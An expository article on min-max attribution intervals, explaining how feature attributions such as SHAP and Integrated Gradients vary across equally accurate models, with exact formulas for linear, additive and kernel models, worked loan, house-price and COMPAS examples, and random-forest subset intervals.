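# Min-max attribution intervals: whether a feature's contribution keeps its sign across equally good models

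## Feature attributions and the range they take across equally good models

A feature attribution is a signed number for how much one input, or feature, raised or lowered a statistical model's prediction in a single case. Many models can fit the same data about equally well but give the same feature different attributions, even ones with opposite signs. A feature's min-max attribution interval runs from its lowest attribution to its highest across all of these models. Analysts use it to check whether the direction of a feature's contribution is the same in every good model or depends on which one they happened to train.

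Take an invented case. A bank has three models that score loan applicants, and all three predict past repayments with the same accuracy. Each gives one applicant a score of 60, where the average score among earlier applicants is 55. An attribution method divides the extra five points among three features, with these results:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
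| Income | +6 | +7 | +8 | +7 |
| Existing debt | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2.7 |
| Years at current address | +2 | +1 | −1 | +0.7 |

The min-max interval for years at current address is [−1, +2], which crosses zero, so the models disagree on the feature's sign. An applicant who saw only the average, which is positive, would conclude that a settled address had helped, even though it counted against them in model C and the bank has no reason based on accuracy to prefer A or B to C. Income has sign consensus because all three models give it a positive attribution, with an interval of [+6, +8].

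### What an attribution measures

Here, a model is a function *f* that turns a list of features *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) into a number such as a credit score. Features are the recorded inputs, such as income, debt or the brightness of a pixel. Analysts compare models by their loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions over a dataset. With squared error, for instance, the penalty for predicting 60 when the true value is 57 is 9. Models are equally good when their losses are equal or nearly equal.

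An attribution also needs a baseline, the reference case or data against which it explains the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people blame a cause, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, the paper suggests a black image. For the loan models, the baseline is the pool of earlier applicants.

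SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is an attribution method that takes a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it as a walk from ignorance to the prediction. The walk starts at the model's average prediction over the baseline data, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and each feature's marginal contribution is the change in the expected prediction at its step. Features interact, so the size of a step can depend on what came before it. SHAP removes the dependence by averaging over every possible ordering of the features:

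$$\phi_j(f,x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the features in the set *S*, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before feature *j*. Computing *v*(*S*) exactly is hard, so software usually treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones from the baseline data. For a linear model, the sum then simplifies to *w*_j(*x*_j − E[*x*_j]), where *w*_j is the feature's weight and E[*x*_j] is its average in the baseline data.

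Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature effects, only this one meets three conditions: the effects add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. The theorem determines each feature's attribution for a given model, but not which of several equally good models to explain.

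Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for neural networks, replaces the orderings with a straight line. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. The method moves from a baseline case *x*′ to the actual case *x*, accumulates the gradient for feature *j* along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

$$\phi_j(f,x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

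The gradient at the end point alone can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution would be zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of *x* = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

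With either method the attributions for one case add up to the gap, meaning the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j(f,x)=f(x)-f_{\text{baseline}}$$

For SHAP, the baseline prediction is the average prediction over the baseline data. In any single ordering, the steps lead from that average to *f*(*x*), so they sum to the gap, and so does their average over orderings. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline prediction is *f*(*x*′), and the attributions sum to the gap by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Because attributions sum to the gap, each column of the loan table adds up to five. If two models have the same gap and income has a larger attribution in one of them, some other feature must have a smaller attribution in that model.

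Two methods whose attributions add up to the same total can still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Its value rises by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight path between them, where the first input is always the smaller, so it assigns that input the whole 1. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can move. The minimum stays at zero until both have moved, so whichever input moves second is assigned the whole 1, and each input averages one half. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

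The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. Income contributes +1 when the baseline is a pool of applicants who earn 40 thousand on average, but −1 when it is a pool of approved applicants who average 60 thousand. A min-max interval therefore holds the attribution method and the baseline fixed and varies only the model. Both methods depend on a model only through the function it computes, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Two networks with different internal weights but identical outputs for every possible input therefore receive identical attributions, and the difference in weights does not widen the interval.

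### The Rashomon effect

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people testify about one incident, report the same facts and tell very different stories. His main example was a linear regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within one percent of the lowest. Breiman printed three possible equations of this kind and observed that they differed in which variables appeared important.

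Only one variable, the eighth, appears in more than one of his equations. Its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, and the remaining equation omits it. For a case one unit above the baseline average on that variable, the linear formula above gives attributions of −0.6, −13.2 and 0. The size of the contribution varies widely across the equations, but it is never positive, so the interval [−13.2, 0] touches zero without crossing it.

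Breiman found the effect in other kinds of model too. Removing a random two or three percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares sources of randomness in training. Varying the starting weights produced a relatively small set of near-optimal networks, but their attribution profiles often differed markedly. Good models can therefore disagree on the explanation even when there are few of them.

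Two classifiers that make the same predictions can also have different feature attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares how SHAP ranks features in pairs of such classifiers. It defines disagreement as 1 − ρ, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, a measure of how closely two orderings match, and treats disagreement as substantial when ρ is below 0.5. The rankings can differ because SHAP evaluates a model on mixtures, such as one applicant's income combined with another's debt, and two models that agree on every recorded applicant may differ on these mixtures. However, rank correlation detects sign changes poorly. In the loan table, all three models rank income first, years at current address second and debt last, so ρ is 1 and the measured disagreement is zero for every pair, even though the address feature's attribution goes from +2 to −1.

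Equally good models can agree on which feature matters most. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 good models from two different families on wine-quality data, and the same feature ranked first for essentially every test case. That result depends partly on the attribution method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case and tends to pick out the same dominant feature in all models. SHAP preserved more of the variation between them. The paper also notes that the dataset is comparatively simple and may contain little redundancy. Models that agree on the top feature may still differ on the signs of weaker features, whose attributions are closer to zero and can change sign with a smaller shift.

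### From a set of models to an interval

Breiman suggested aggregating many competing models as one possible fix. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, instead kept the models apart and studied the extremes. They called the collection of near-optimal models a Rashomon set. Written with a loss threshold ε, the definition is:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

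The symbol 𝓕 stands for the model class, the family of models under consideration, such as all linear models on the bank's features, and *L*(*f*) is the loss of model *f* on the data. The tolerance δ is how much worse than the best model a member may be:

$$\delta=\varepsilon-\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}}L(f)$$

If the lowest achievable loss is 0.200 and the threshold is 0.202, the tolerance is 0.002. This is one percent of the lowest loss, the same margin as in Breiman's regression example. Here ε is the threshold itself, while Fisher and colleagues use ε for the excess over the loss of a chosen reference model.

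Fisher and colleagues applied their set to global importance, which is how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. They measured it by dividing the model's loss after the feature's values are scrambled to make them uninformative by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They called the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set "model class reliance". One use they had in mind was studying models that outsiders cannot inspect. They examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, by finding how much any accurate imitation of it could rely on race or sex. The hidden model's reliance lies inside the range if at least one good model in the class relies on those features to the same degree. The ratio measures how much accuracy depends on a feature, but it does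 not show whether the feature pushed a particular defendant's score up or down.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, proposed doing the same for signed attributions of single predictions. They first posted the work in October 2021 and revised it in January and December 2023. For feature *j* and case *x*, the min-max interval is:

$$\Big[\ \inf_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\phi_j(f,x),\ \ \sup_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)}\phi_j(f,x)\ \Big]$$

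The definition uses the infimum (greatest lower bound) and supremum (least upper bound) instead of the minimum and maximum because a Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, and attributions may approach an extreme value that no single model attains. This reduces a question about infinitely many models to finding two numbers, and how hard they are to find depends on the model class. Every good model gives the feature a positive attribution if the lower end is above zero, and a negative one if the upper end is below zero. Raising the tolerance only adds models to the set, so an interval can widen but never shrink, and a sign consensus at one tolerance may fail at a larger one that the analyst could equally have chosen.

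Each interval describes a single feature, so two features' intervals can overlap even when every good model ranks the features in the same order. Suppose one feature has attributions of 1 and 3 in two models, and another has 2 and 4, respectively. The intervals [1, 3] and [2, 4] overlap, but the second feature has the larger attribution in both models. Checking whether the ranking changes requires comparing the two attributions within each model.

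*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) and *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge and colleagues) both address the problem that explaining a single model can mislead when other near-optimal models yield different attributions. Li, Barnard and Deng look for a small sample of good models with diverse attributions. Laberge and colleagues attribute the diversity of good models to limited data, and they do not try to reduce it by selecting or blending models. They report a statement about attributions only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. For the loan applicant, "income raised the score" and "debt lowered the score" are true of every model, so the bank can report them. "Years at current address raised the score" is false for model C, and the opposite statement is false for models A and B, so the bank would report no direction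 for that feature.

The statements about relative importance that satisfy the rule form a partial order. One feature ranks above another only if both have sign consensus and every good model gives the higher-ranked feature an attribution at least as large in absolute size. A feature without sign consensus has no rank. In the loan case, income ranks above debt, but years at current address is unranked, even though its attribution is smaller than debt's in all three models.

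## Exact intervals for linear, additive and kernel models

For linear regression with squared loss, a short formula finds the lowest and highest attributions across all good models, which are infinitely many and so can't be checked one by one. The weights of these models fill an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution, and each attribution is a linear function of those weights. A linear function on an ellipsoid takes its lowest and highest values at two opposite points, which the formula locates. The same argument applies to additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature, and to kernel ridge regression, which also lets features interact.

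### The ellipsoid of good models

An additive model predicts a constant plus one curve per feature. Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions, called basis functions. In linear regression every feature has a single basis function, the feature itself, so its curve is a straight line. A spline uses several basis functions per feature, made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and its curve can bend. In both cases the prediction is linear in the weights:

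$$f_\omega(x)=h(x)^\top\omega$$

Here *h*(*x*) lists the values of all the basis functions for case *x*, including a constant 1, and ω lists the weights. Let *H* be the matrix whose *N* rows are *h*(*x*) for the *N* cases in the data, and let *y* hold the true values. The loss is the mean squared error:

$$L(\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\lVert y-H\omega\rVert^2$$

Write ω̂ for the least-squares weights, which minimise this loss. At the minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, which means that *H*ᵀ(*y* − *H*ω̂) = 0. Now move the weights from ω̂ to some other ω. The errors change from *y* − *H*ω̂ to (*y* − *H*ω̂) − *H*(ω − ω̂), and squaring them gives three terms:

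$$L(\omega)=L(\hat\omega)-\frac{2}{N}(\omega-\hat\omega)^\top H^\top(y-H\hat\omega)+\frac{1}{N}\lVert H(\omega-\hat\omega)\rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero because it contains *H*ᵀ(*y* − *H*ω̂). The last term is therefore the model's excess loss, and the condition for membership in the Rashomon set is:

$$(\omega-\hat\omega)^\top A\,(\omega-\hat\omega)\le\delta,\qquad A=\frac{H^\top H}{N}$$

This inequality describes an ellipse for two weights and an ellipsoid for more. The description is exact, so it holds for large tolerances as well as small ones.

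The left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the new model's predictions and those of the least-squares model. A model is therefore good if its predictions on the data differ from the least-squares model's by at most √δ, in the root-mean-square sense. The ellipsoid is long in directions where large changes in the weights barely change the predictions. Its shape depends only on the features, because *A* does not contain the true values *y*, which determine where the centre lies.

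The derivation assumes that *A* has an inverse. This assumption fails if, for example, a dataset records income in both dollars and thousands of dollars, because an analyst can then add any amount to one weight and cancel the effect by adjusting the other. The Rashomon set is unbounded in that direction, and the interval for each income feature covers the whole number line.

### The formula for the interval

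In an additive model, the SHAP attribution of feature *j* is the height of its curve at *x*_j minus the curve's average height over the baseline data. The order in which SHAP reveals the features makes no difference, because no curve depends on another feature. Since the curve is a weighted sum, so is the attribution:

$$\phi_j(f_\omega,x)=\sum_{k\in G_j}\omega_k\big(h_k(x_j)-\bar h_k\big)=a^\top\omega$$

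The set *G*_j contains the basis functions that belong to feature *j*, and *h̄*_k is the average of basis function *k* over the baseline data. For each basis function in *G*_j, the vector *a* holds its value at the case minus this average. All other entries are zero. The vector depends on the case, the baseline and the feature, but not on the model. Integrated Gradients with a single baseline case gives the same expression, with each basis function's value at the baseline replacing its average.

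To find the extremes of *a*ᵀω, it helps to stretch the ellipsoid into a ball. Set *v* = *A*^{1/2}(ω − ω̂). The membership condition becomes ‖*v*‖² ≤ δ, a ball of radius √δ, and the attribution becomes:

$$a^\top\omega=a^\top\hat\omega+\big(A^{-1/2}a\big)^\top v$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is largest when *v* points in the same direction as *A*^{−1/2}*a* and smallest when it points the opposite way. Its value at these two points is plus or minus √δ times the length of *A*^{−1/2}*a*, and that length is √(*a*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*a*). The min-max interval is therefore:

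$$a^\top\hat\omega\ \pm\ \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{a^\top A^{-1}a}$$

The interval is centered on the least-squares model's attribution. The tolerance sets how much worse than the least-squares model a model may be. The half-width is the square root of the tolerance multiplied by a factor that measures how loosely the data determine the attribution. The interval therefore widens quickly as the tolerance rises from zero and more slowly after that, and doubling its width requires quadrupling the tolerance.

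The formula also gives the tolerance at which sign consensus ends. Setting the end nearer to zero equal to zero and solving for δ gives:

$$\delta_0=\frac{(a^\top\hat\omega)^2}{a^\top A^{-1}a}$$

The feature's contribution has the same sign in every good model as long as the tolerance δ is below δ₀. The interval touches zero at δ₀ and includes both signs above it. Reporting δ₀ shows readers how much accuracy they would have to give up to get a model with the opposite sign, whatever tolerance they prefer.

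### An earlier result for linear regression

The formula for linear models predates its use for feature attributions. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) addresses the problem that scientists choose among many defensible analyses and may unintentionally settle on one that favours their hypothesis. It proposes reporting a "hacking interval", the range of results that reasonable researchers could have reached from the same data. The paper uses "hacking" as in "hackathon", without implying dishonesty.

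One version of the hacking interval lists the permitted choices. For example, a researcher predicts an outcome by averaging the nearest neighbours of a new point. The best number of neighbours is five, which gives a prediction of 0.6, but allowing any number from three to seven gives a range from 0.57 to 0.70. The other version, the tethered hacking interval, requires only that the model's loss stay below a threshold. It runs from the lowest to the highest value of some quantity over a Rashomon set, and the quantity can be a coefficient, a prediction or anything else computed from a model.

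For least squares, Coker and colleagues derive the range of a single coefficient β and of the prediction for a new case *x*. They write θ for the threshold on the sum of squared errors and SSE for the lowest achievable sum:

$$\hat\beta\pm\sqrt{\theta-\mathrm{SSE}}\,\sqrt{V},\qquad x^\top\hat\beta\pm\sqrt{\theta-\mathrm{SSE}}\,\sqrt{x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x}$$

In the first expression, *V* is the coefficient's diagonal entry in (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. In the second, β̂ is the whole vector of coefficients. Both expressions use sums, which are *N* times the averages used above, so θ − SSE equals *N*δ, (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ equals *A*⁻¹/*N*, and the factors of *N* cancel. Replacing the case *x* in the prediction formula with the vector *a* gives exactly the attribution interval. *Partial Order in Chaos* applies this geometry to attributions and extends it to splines and kernels.

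Coker and colleagues simulated 500 observations in which a treatment raises the outcome by 2, and fitted a regression with the treatment and several polynomial terms. The estimated effect was 2.16. Models with up to 10 percent more squared error than the best one gave effects from 1.52 to 2.80. For a treated person compared with an untreated baseline, the treatment's attribution equals this coefficient, so it has sign consensus. The interval's half-width of 0.64 grows with the square root of the tolerance, so the interval would reach zero only at a tolerance of about 114 percent, which means more than twice the squared error of the best model.

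They also prove that an ordinary confidence interval for a regression coefficient has the same centre and form, and that the two intervals coincide when:

$$\theta=\mathrm{SSE}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-p-1}\right)$$

Here *t* is the critical value of the t distribution at the chosen confidence level, and *n* − *p* − 1 is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. With 500 observations and a 95 percent level, the two intervals match when the tolerance is about 0.8 percent of the lowest loss. The 10 percent tolerance in the simulation therefore produces an interval about three and a half times as wide as the confidence interval. Even when the intervals match, the confidence level describes what would happen over repeated samples if the errors were normally distributed, while the tolerance describes the models available for one fixed dataset.

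### Two features

The effect of the second factor is easiest to see with two features. Suppose both are standardised, meaning that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and that least squares gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The first feature has the value *x*₁ = 1 in the case at hand, the baseline is the average of the data, and δ is 0.02. The constant can be left out because standardised features are uncorrelated with it. If the correlation between the features is ρ, then:

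$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a^\top A^{-1}a=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The attribution in the fitted model is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, whatever the correlation. The square root of 0.02 is 0.141, and dividing by √(1 − ρ²) gives the half-width:

| Correlation | Half-width | Interval | Tolerance δ₀ at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | [0.159, 0.441] | 0.090 |
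| 0.5 | 0.163 | [0.137, 0.463] | 0.068 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | [−0.024, 0.624] | 0.017 |

At a correlation of 0.9 the interval crosses zero, because a change in one weight can largely cancel a change in the other. It first reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.88. The fitted model alone gives 0.3 in every row.

The derivation also identifies the model at each end of the interval, so readers can check its loss directly. At a correlation of 0.9, the model at the lower end has weights −0.024 and 0.792. Its first weight is 0.324 lower than the fitted model's, and its second is 0.292 higher. If the features were uncorrelated, these changes would add 0.324² + 0.292² = 0.191 to the loss. With the correlation, the cross term 2 × 0.9 × 0.324 × 0.292 reduces this by 0.171, leaving an excess of 0.02, exactly the tolerance.

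The same formula can compare two features, because the difference between their attributions is also a linear function of the weights. Suppose the second feature also has the value 1 and the features are uncorrelated. Its interval is [0.359, 0.641], which overlaps with the first feature's [0.159, 0.441]. For the difference, *a* is (−1, 1) and *a*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*a* is 2, so the interval is 0.2 ± 0.2, or [0, 0.4]. Both attributions are positive in every good model, and the second is never smaller than the first, so the second feature ranks higher in the partial order despite the overlap. Any larger tolerance would remove this ranking, because the lower end of the difference interval is already 0.

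### House prices

*Partial Order in Chaos* uses an additive model with splines to predict the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features. The cheapest house has no garage, so its GarageArea is 0. As expected, this has a negative attribution in the fitted model, but the interval crosses zero because having no garage raises the predicted price relative to the baseline in some of the good models. For an expensive house, the same feature has sign consensus.

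This could not happen if the model were linear in garage area. The attribution would then be a single weight times the distance of *x*_j from its average, and the interval would be:

$$(x_j-\bar x_j)\,\hat\omega_j\ \pm\ \lvert x_j-\bar x_j\rvert\,\sqrt{\delta\,(A^{-1})_{jj}}$$

Doubling the garage's distance from the average size would double both the interval's centre and its half-width. Putting the garage the same distance on the other side of the average would flip the interval around zero. Neither change affects whether the interval crosses zero, which depends only on whether the weight has the same sign in every good model. A linear feature therefore has sign consensus for every house or for none, except for houses exactly at the average, where every model gives an attribution of zero.

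A curve has several weights, and the data may fix its height well at one garage size and poorly at another. An invented example with a step-shaped curve makes this concrete. Suppose a model predicts prices from garage size alone, with a separate constant for houses that have no garage, an ordinary one or a large one. If a share *p* of the houses falls into a category, the second factor in the formula works out as √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so attributions for rare categories have wide intervals. With √δ equal to 5 thousand dollars, the intervals might look like this:

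| Garage | Share of houses | Attribution, thousand dollars | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −15 | 21.8 | [−36.8, +6.8] |
| Ordinary | 70% | −5 | 3.3 | [−8.3, −1.7] |
| Large | 25% | +17 | 8.7 | [+8.3, +25.7] |

Only the garage size that few houses have lacks sign consensus, although its attribution is three times as large as that of an ordinary garage. Changing the prediction for 5 percent of the houses adds little to the average loss, so good models can disagree widely about them. Splines reduce this effect by sharing information between neighbouring garage sizes, but their intervals can also widen where data are sparse. Correlation with other features, such as house size, can widen the intervals further.

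In an additive model, the other features of the house do not affect this interval. With the same baseline, every house without a garage has the same interval for GarageArea. The contrast between the two houses in the example therefore comes from their garages, not their prices.

The stated tolerance for this case is 200. Because it applies to squared error, its unit is the square of the price unit, not dollars. If prices are in thousands of dollars, √200 is about 14.1, so a good model's predictions may differ from the fitted model's by about $14,100 in the root-mean-square sense. If prices were in single dollars, the permitted difference would be about $14. With so small a difference, the interval for a realistic garage effect would hardly ever include zero, so the result fits prices in thousands of dollars.

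The effect on accuracy depends on how good the best model is. If its root-mean-square error were $30,000, its mean squared error would be 900 when computed in thousands of dollars. The tolerance would admit models with a mean squared error up to 1,100, or a root-mean-square error of about $33,200. If the loss were computed in single dollars, the same numerical tolerance would raise the permitted root-mean-square error by a third of a cent. Stating the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest loss avoids the problem, because a percentage does not depend on the units.

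### Kernel ridge regression

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, such as a prior arrest that matters more for a young defendant than for an old one. Kernel ridge regression can. It relies on a kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′), a function that measures how similar two cases are. The common Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model gives each training case *x*_i a weight α_i and predicts:

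$$f_\alpha(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

There are as many weights as training cases, and with a Gaussian kernel the model could reproduce any set of distinct cases exactly, including the noise. The "ridge" in the name is a penalty that discourages this by favouring smooth functions. With *K* as the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training cases, and λ as the strength of the penalty, the regularised loss is:

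$$L_\lambda(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N}\lVert y-K\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\,\alpha^\top K\alpha$$

Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so the earlier argument carries over. Expanding the loss around its minimiser α̂ again removes the linear term, and the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid with a new matrix:

$$(\alpha-\hat\alpha)^\top A_\lambda(\alpha-\hat\alpha)\le\delta,\qquad A_\lambda=\frac{K^2}{N}+\lambda K$$

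The attributions remain linear in the weights. Integrated Gradients is linear because it depends on the model through its derivatives, and the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. The entry of *a* for training case *i* is the attribution that feature *j* would receive if the model were the single function *k*(*x*_i, ·). SHAP is linear because it only adds and subtracts expected outputs. The formula for the interval is unchanged, except that α̂ and *A*_λ replace ω̂ and *A*.

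A feature's interval now depends on the whole case, because each similarity involves all the features. Two defendants with the same age can have different intervals for age, and one interval may cross zero while the other does not.

The penalty also changes which models count as good. A model with the same squared error as the best one can still fall outside the Rashomon set if its function is too rough. The choice of λ therefore affects the width of the interval, in a direction that is hard to predict. At a fixed δ, a weaker penalty allows rougher models and widens the interval. But it also lowers the minimum achievable loss, so a tolerance stated as a percentage of that loss shrinks.

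The interval is exact for models of the form above, which use only similarities to training cases. Mathematicians often consider the larger family of all functions the kernel can generate. The best model in that family always has the form above, but the models with the most extreme attributions may not. The family also includes functions that are zero at every training case and vary in between, and adding a small multiple of one to a model changes the penalty but not the training errors. For this larger family, the interval is an inner approximation, so it can be too narrow.

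The formula applies only to models that are linear in their weights, and some kernel methods are not. Coker and colleagues also study a model that predicts by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, where the analyst chooses how to measure distance. Its adjustable parameters are inside the kernel, so the loss is not quadratic in them. In their example, the best model predicts −0.32 for a new point, and good models range from −0.94 to 1.17. The best prediction is much closer to the lower end than the upper, which cannot happen when the formula applies.

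### Two defendants and the COMPAS score

The kernel method's main test case is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that Fisher and colleagues studied. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared pairs of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose scores seemed to contradict their records. James Rivelli, who is white, was charged with felony grand theft and heroin possession and had three prior arrests. Robert Cannon, who is Black, was charged with misdemeanour petty theft and had no prior arrests. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, Rivelli scored 3 (low risk) and Cannon scored 6 (medium risk). Rivelli later committed another grand theft, and Cannon did not reoffend.

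Coker and colleagues asked whether reasonable models would agree on what to predict for these two men. They trained support vector machines on 1,000 other defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and a case's signed distance from the boundary determines its predicted class. Because the loss is not squared error, the Rashomon set is not an ellipsoid and no simple formula gives the ends of the interval. The set is still convex (it contains every point on a line between two of its members), so standard optimisation software can find both ends reliably. They computed both ends for each man, with a tolerance of 5 percent of the lowest loss. The intervals for Rivelli and Cannon both crossed zero, so either man could have received either prediction from a model within that tolerance.

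Those intervals describe predictions of reoffending. *Partial Order in Chaos* examines the COMPAS scores themselves to find which features account for the gap between the two men. It fits kernel ridge models to imitate COMPAS and explains Cannon's predicted score with Rivelli as the baseline, so a positive attribution means that a feature raises Cannon's score relative to Rivelli's. The tolerance is 2 percent of the lowest regularised loss.

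Cannon's race has a positive attribution in the fitted model but a negative one in other models that imitate COMPAS about as well, so its interval crosses zero. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether race increased or decreased the gap, though someone with only the fitted model could report that race was part of the reason for his higher score. Age has a positive attribution in every good model, and it is always the largest, so the analysis does show that age accounts for more of the gap than any other feature in the models.

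These statements describe the kernel models that imitate COMPAS, not COMPAS itself. *Partial Order in Chaos* cautions that the kernel models use seven features, while COMPAS uses 137 factors. If COMPAS relies on a questionnaire answer that is more common among younger people, the good models may all attribute its effect to age because they lack that answer. Their agreement would then result from the missing information. The attribution for race can likewise include the effect of unrecorded factors that differ between racial groups.

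Another defendant in the analysis by Coker and colleagues shows how much a short list of features can leave out. He had no prior offences but a COMPAS score of 10. His current charges included battery, tampering with a victim and delivering cocaine, but the support vector machines' only input about these charges was whether the most recent one was a felony. With no priors, his interval was low.

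## Intervals for random forests, decision trees and neural networks

Random forests, decision trees and neural networks are not linear in a fixed set of weights, so their Rashomon sets are not ellipsoids and the formula for linear models does not apply. Analysts have to search for the extreme attributions instead. For random forests, they can find the extremes across a very large family of good forests by sorting a list of numbers. For small decision trees, software can list every good tree. Neither method works for neural networks, so analysts rely on a sample of good networks. An interval computed from only part of a Rashomon set can be too narrow, so it can show that a feature's contribution changes sign but not that the sign stays the same across all good models.

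### Random forests as subsets of a pool

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. To make the trees differ, the training algorithm gives each one a random resample of the data and considers only a random selection of features at each test. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a different seed usually produces a different tree.

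In *Partial Order in Chaos*, the model class consists of all the forests that such seeds could have produced. The analyst trains a large pool 𝒯 of *M* trees, each with its own seed, and treats every subset of the pool as a possible forest. A pool of 1,000 trees has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 such subsets, so nobody can check them one by one. The method works with the forests that have at least *m* trees:

$$\mathcal{H}_{m:}=\Big\{\tfrac{1}{|T|}\textstyle\sum_{t\in T}t\ :\ T\subseteq\mathcal{T},\ |T|\ge m\Big\}$$

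This family is still very large, but its lowest and highest attributions are easy to find. SHAP is linear, so a forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions. The lowest attribution in the family is therefore the mean of the *m* smallest tree attributions, and the highest is the mean of the *m* largest.

Suppose a pool has five trees, whose attributions for a feature are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and a forest needs at least four trees. The interval runs from −0.05, the mean of the four smallest attributions, to 0.15, the mean of the four largest. The full forest's attribution is positive, at 0.04, but leaving out the last tree makes it negative.

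The rule holds because a forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions. Among forests of a fixed size, the one made of the trees with the smallest attributions has the lowest average. Adding another tree to it cannot lower the average, because the new tree's attribution is at least as large as those already included. The forest with the lowest average therefore needs only *m* trees. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the forest with the highest average.

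The choice of *m* strongly affects the width of the interval. For the same five trees:

| Minimum number of trees | Possible forests | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | [0.04, 0.04] |
| 4 | 6 | [−0.05, 0.15] |
| 3 | 16 | [−0.13, 0.23] |
| 2 | 26 | [−0.25, 0.30] |
| 1 | 31 | [−0.40, 0.40] |

Once the trees are trained, the intervals take little computation. The TreeSHAP algorithm computes SHAP attributions for trees in a reasonable time, and the analyst then sorts *M* numbers for each feature and case.

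### How the error threshold sets the size of the forests

The forests in the family also have to be good. A small forest might consist entirely of the pool's worst trees, so *m* must be large enough to keep every such combination below the loss threshold ε. Computing the loss of every subset is impossible, but the sorting rule provides an upper limit. Predictions are averages over trees too, so the rule gives the lowest and highest prediction that any forest with at least *m* trees makes for a given case. One of these two predictions has the largest loss for that case. Averaging the largest losses over *N* test cases gives the bound:

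$$\epsilon^{+}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{H}_{m:}}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case, and *y*_i is the true value for case *x*_i. Every forest in the family has an average loss of at most ε⁺(*m*). The analyst chooses the smallest *m* for which ε⁺(*m*) is at most ε.

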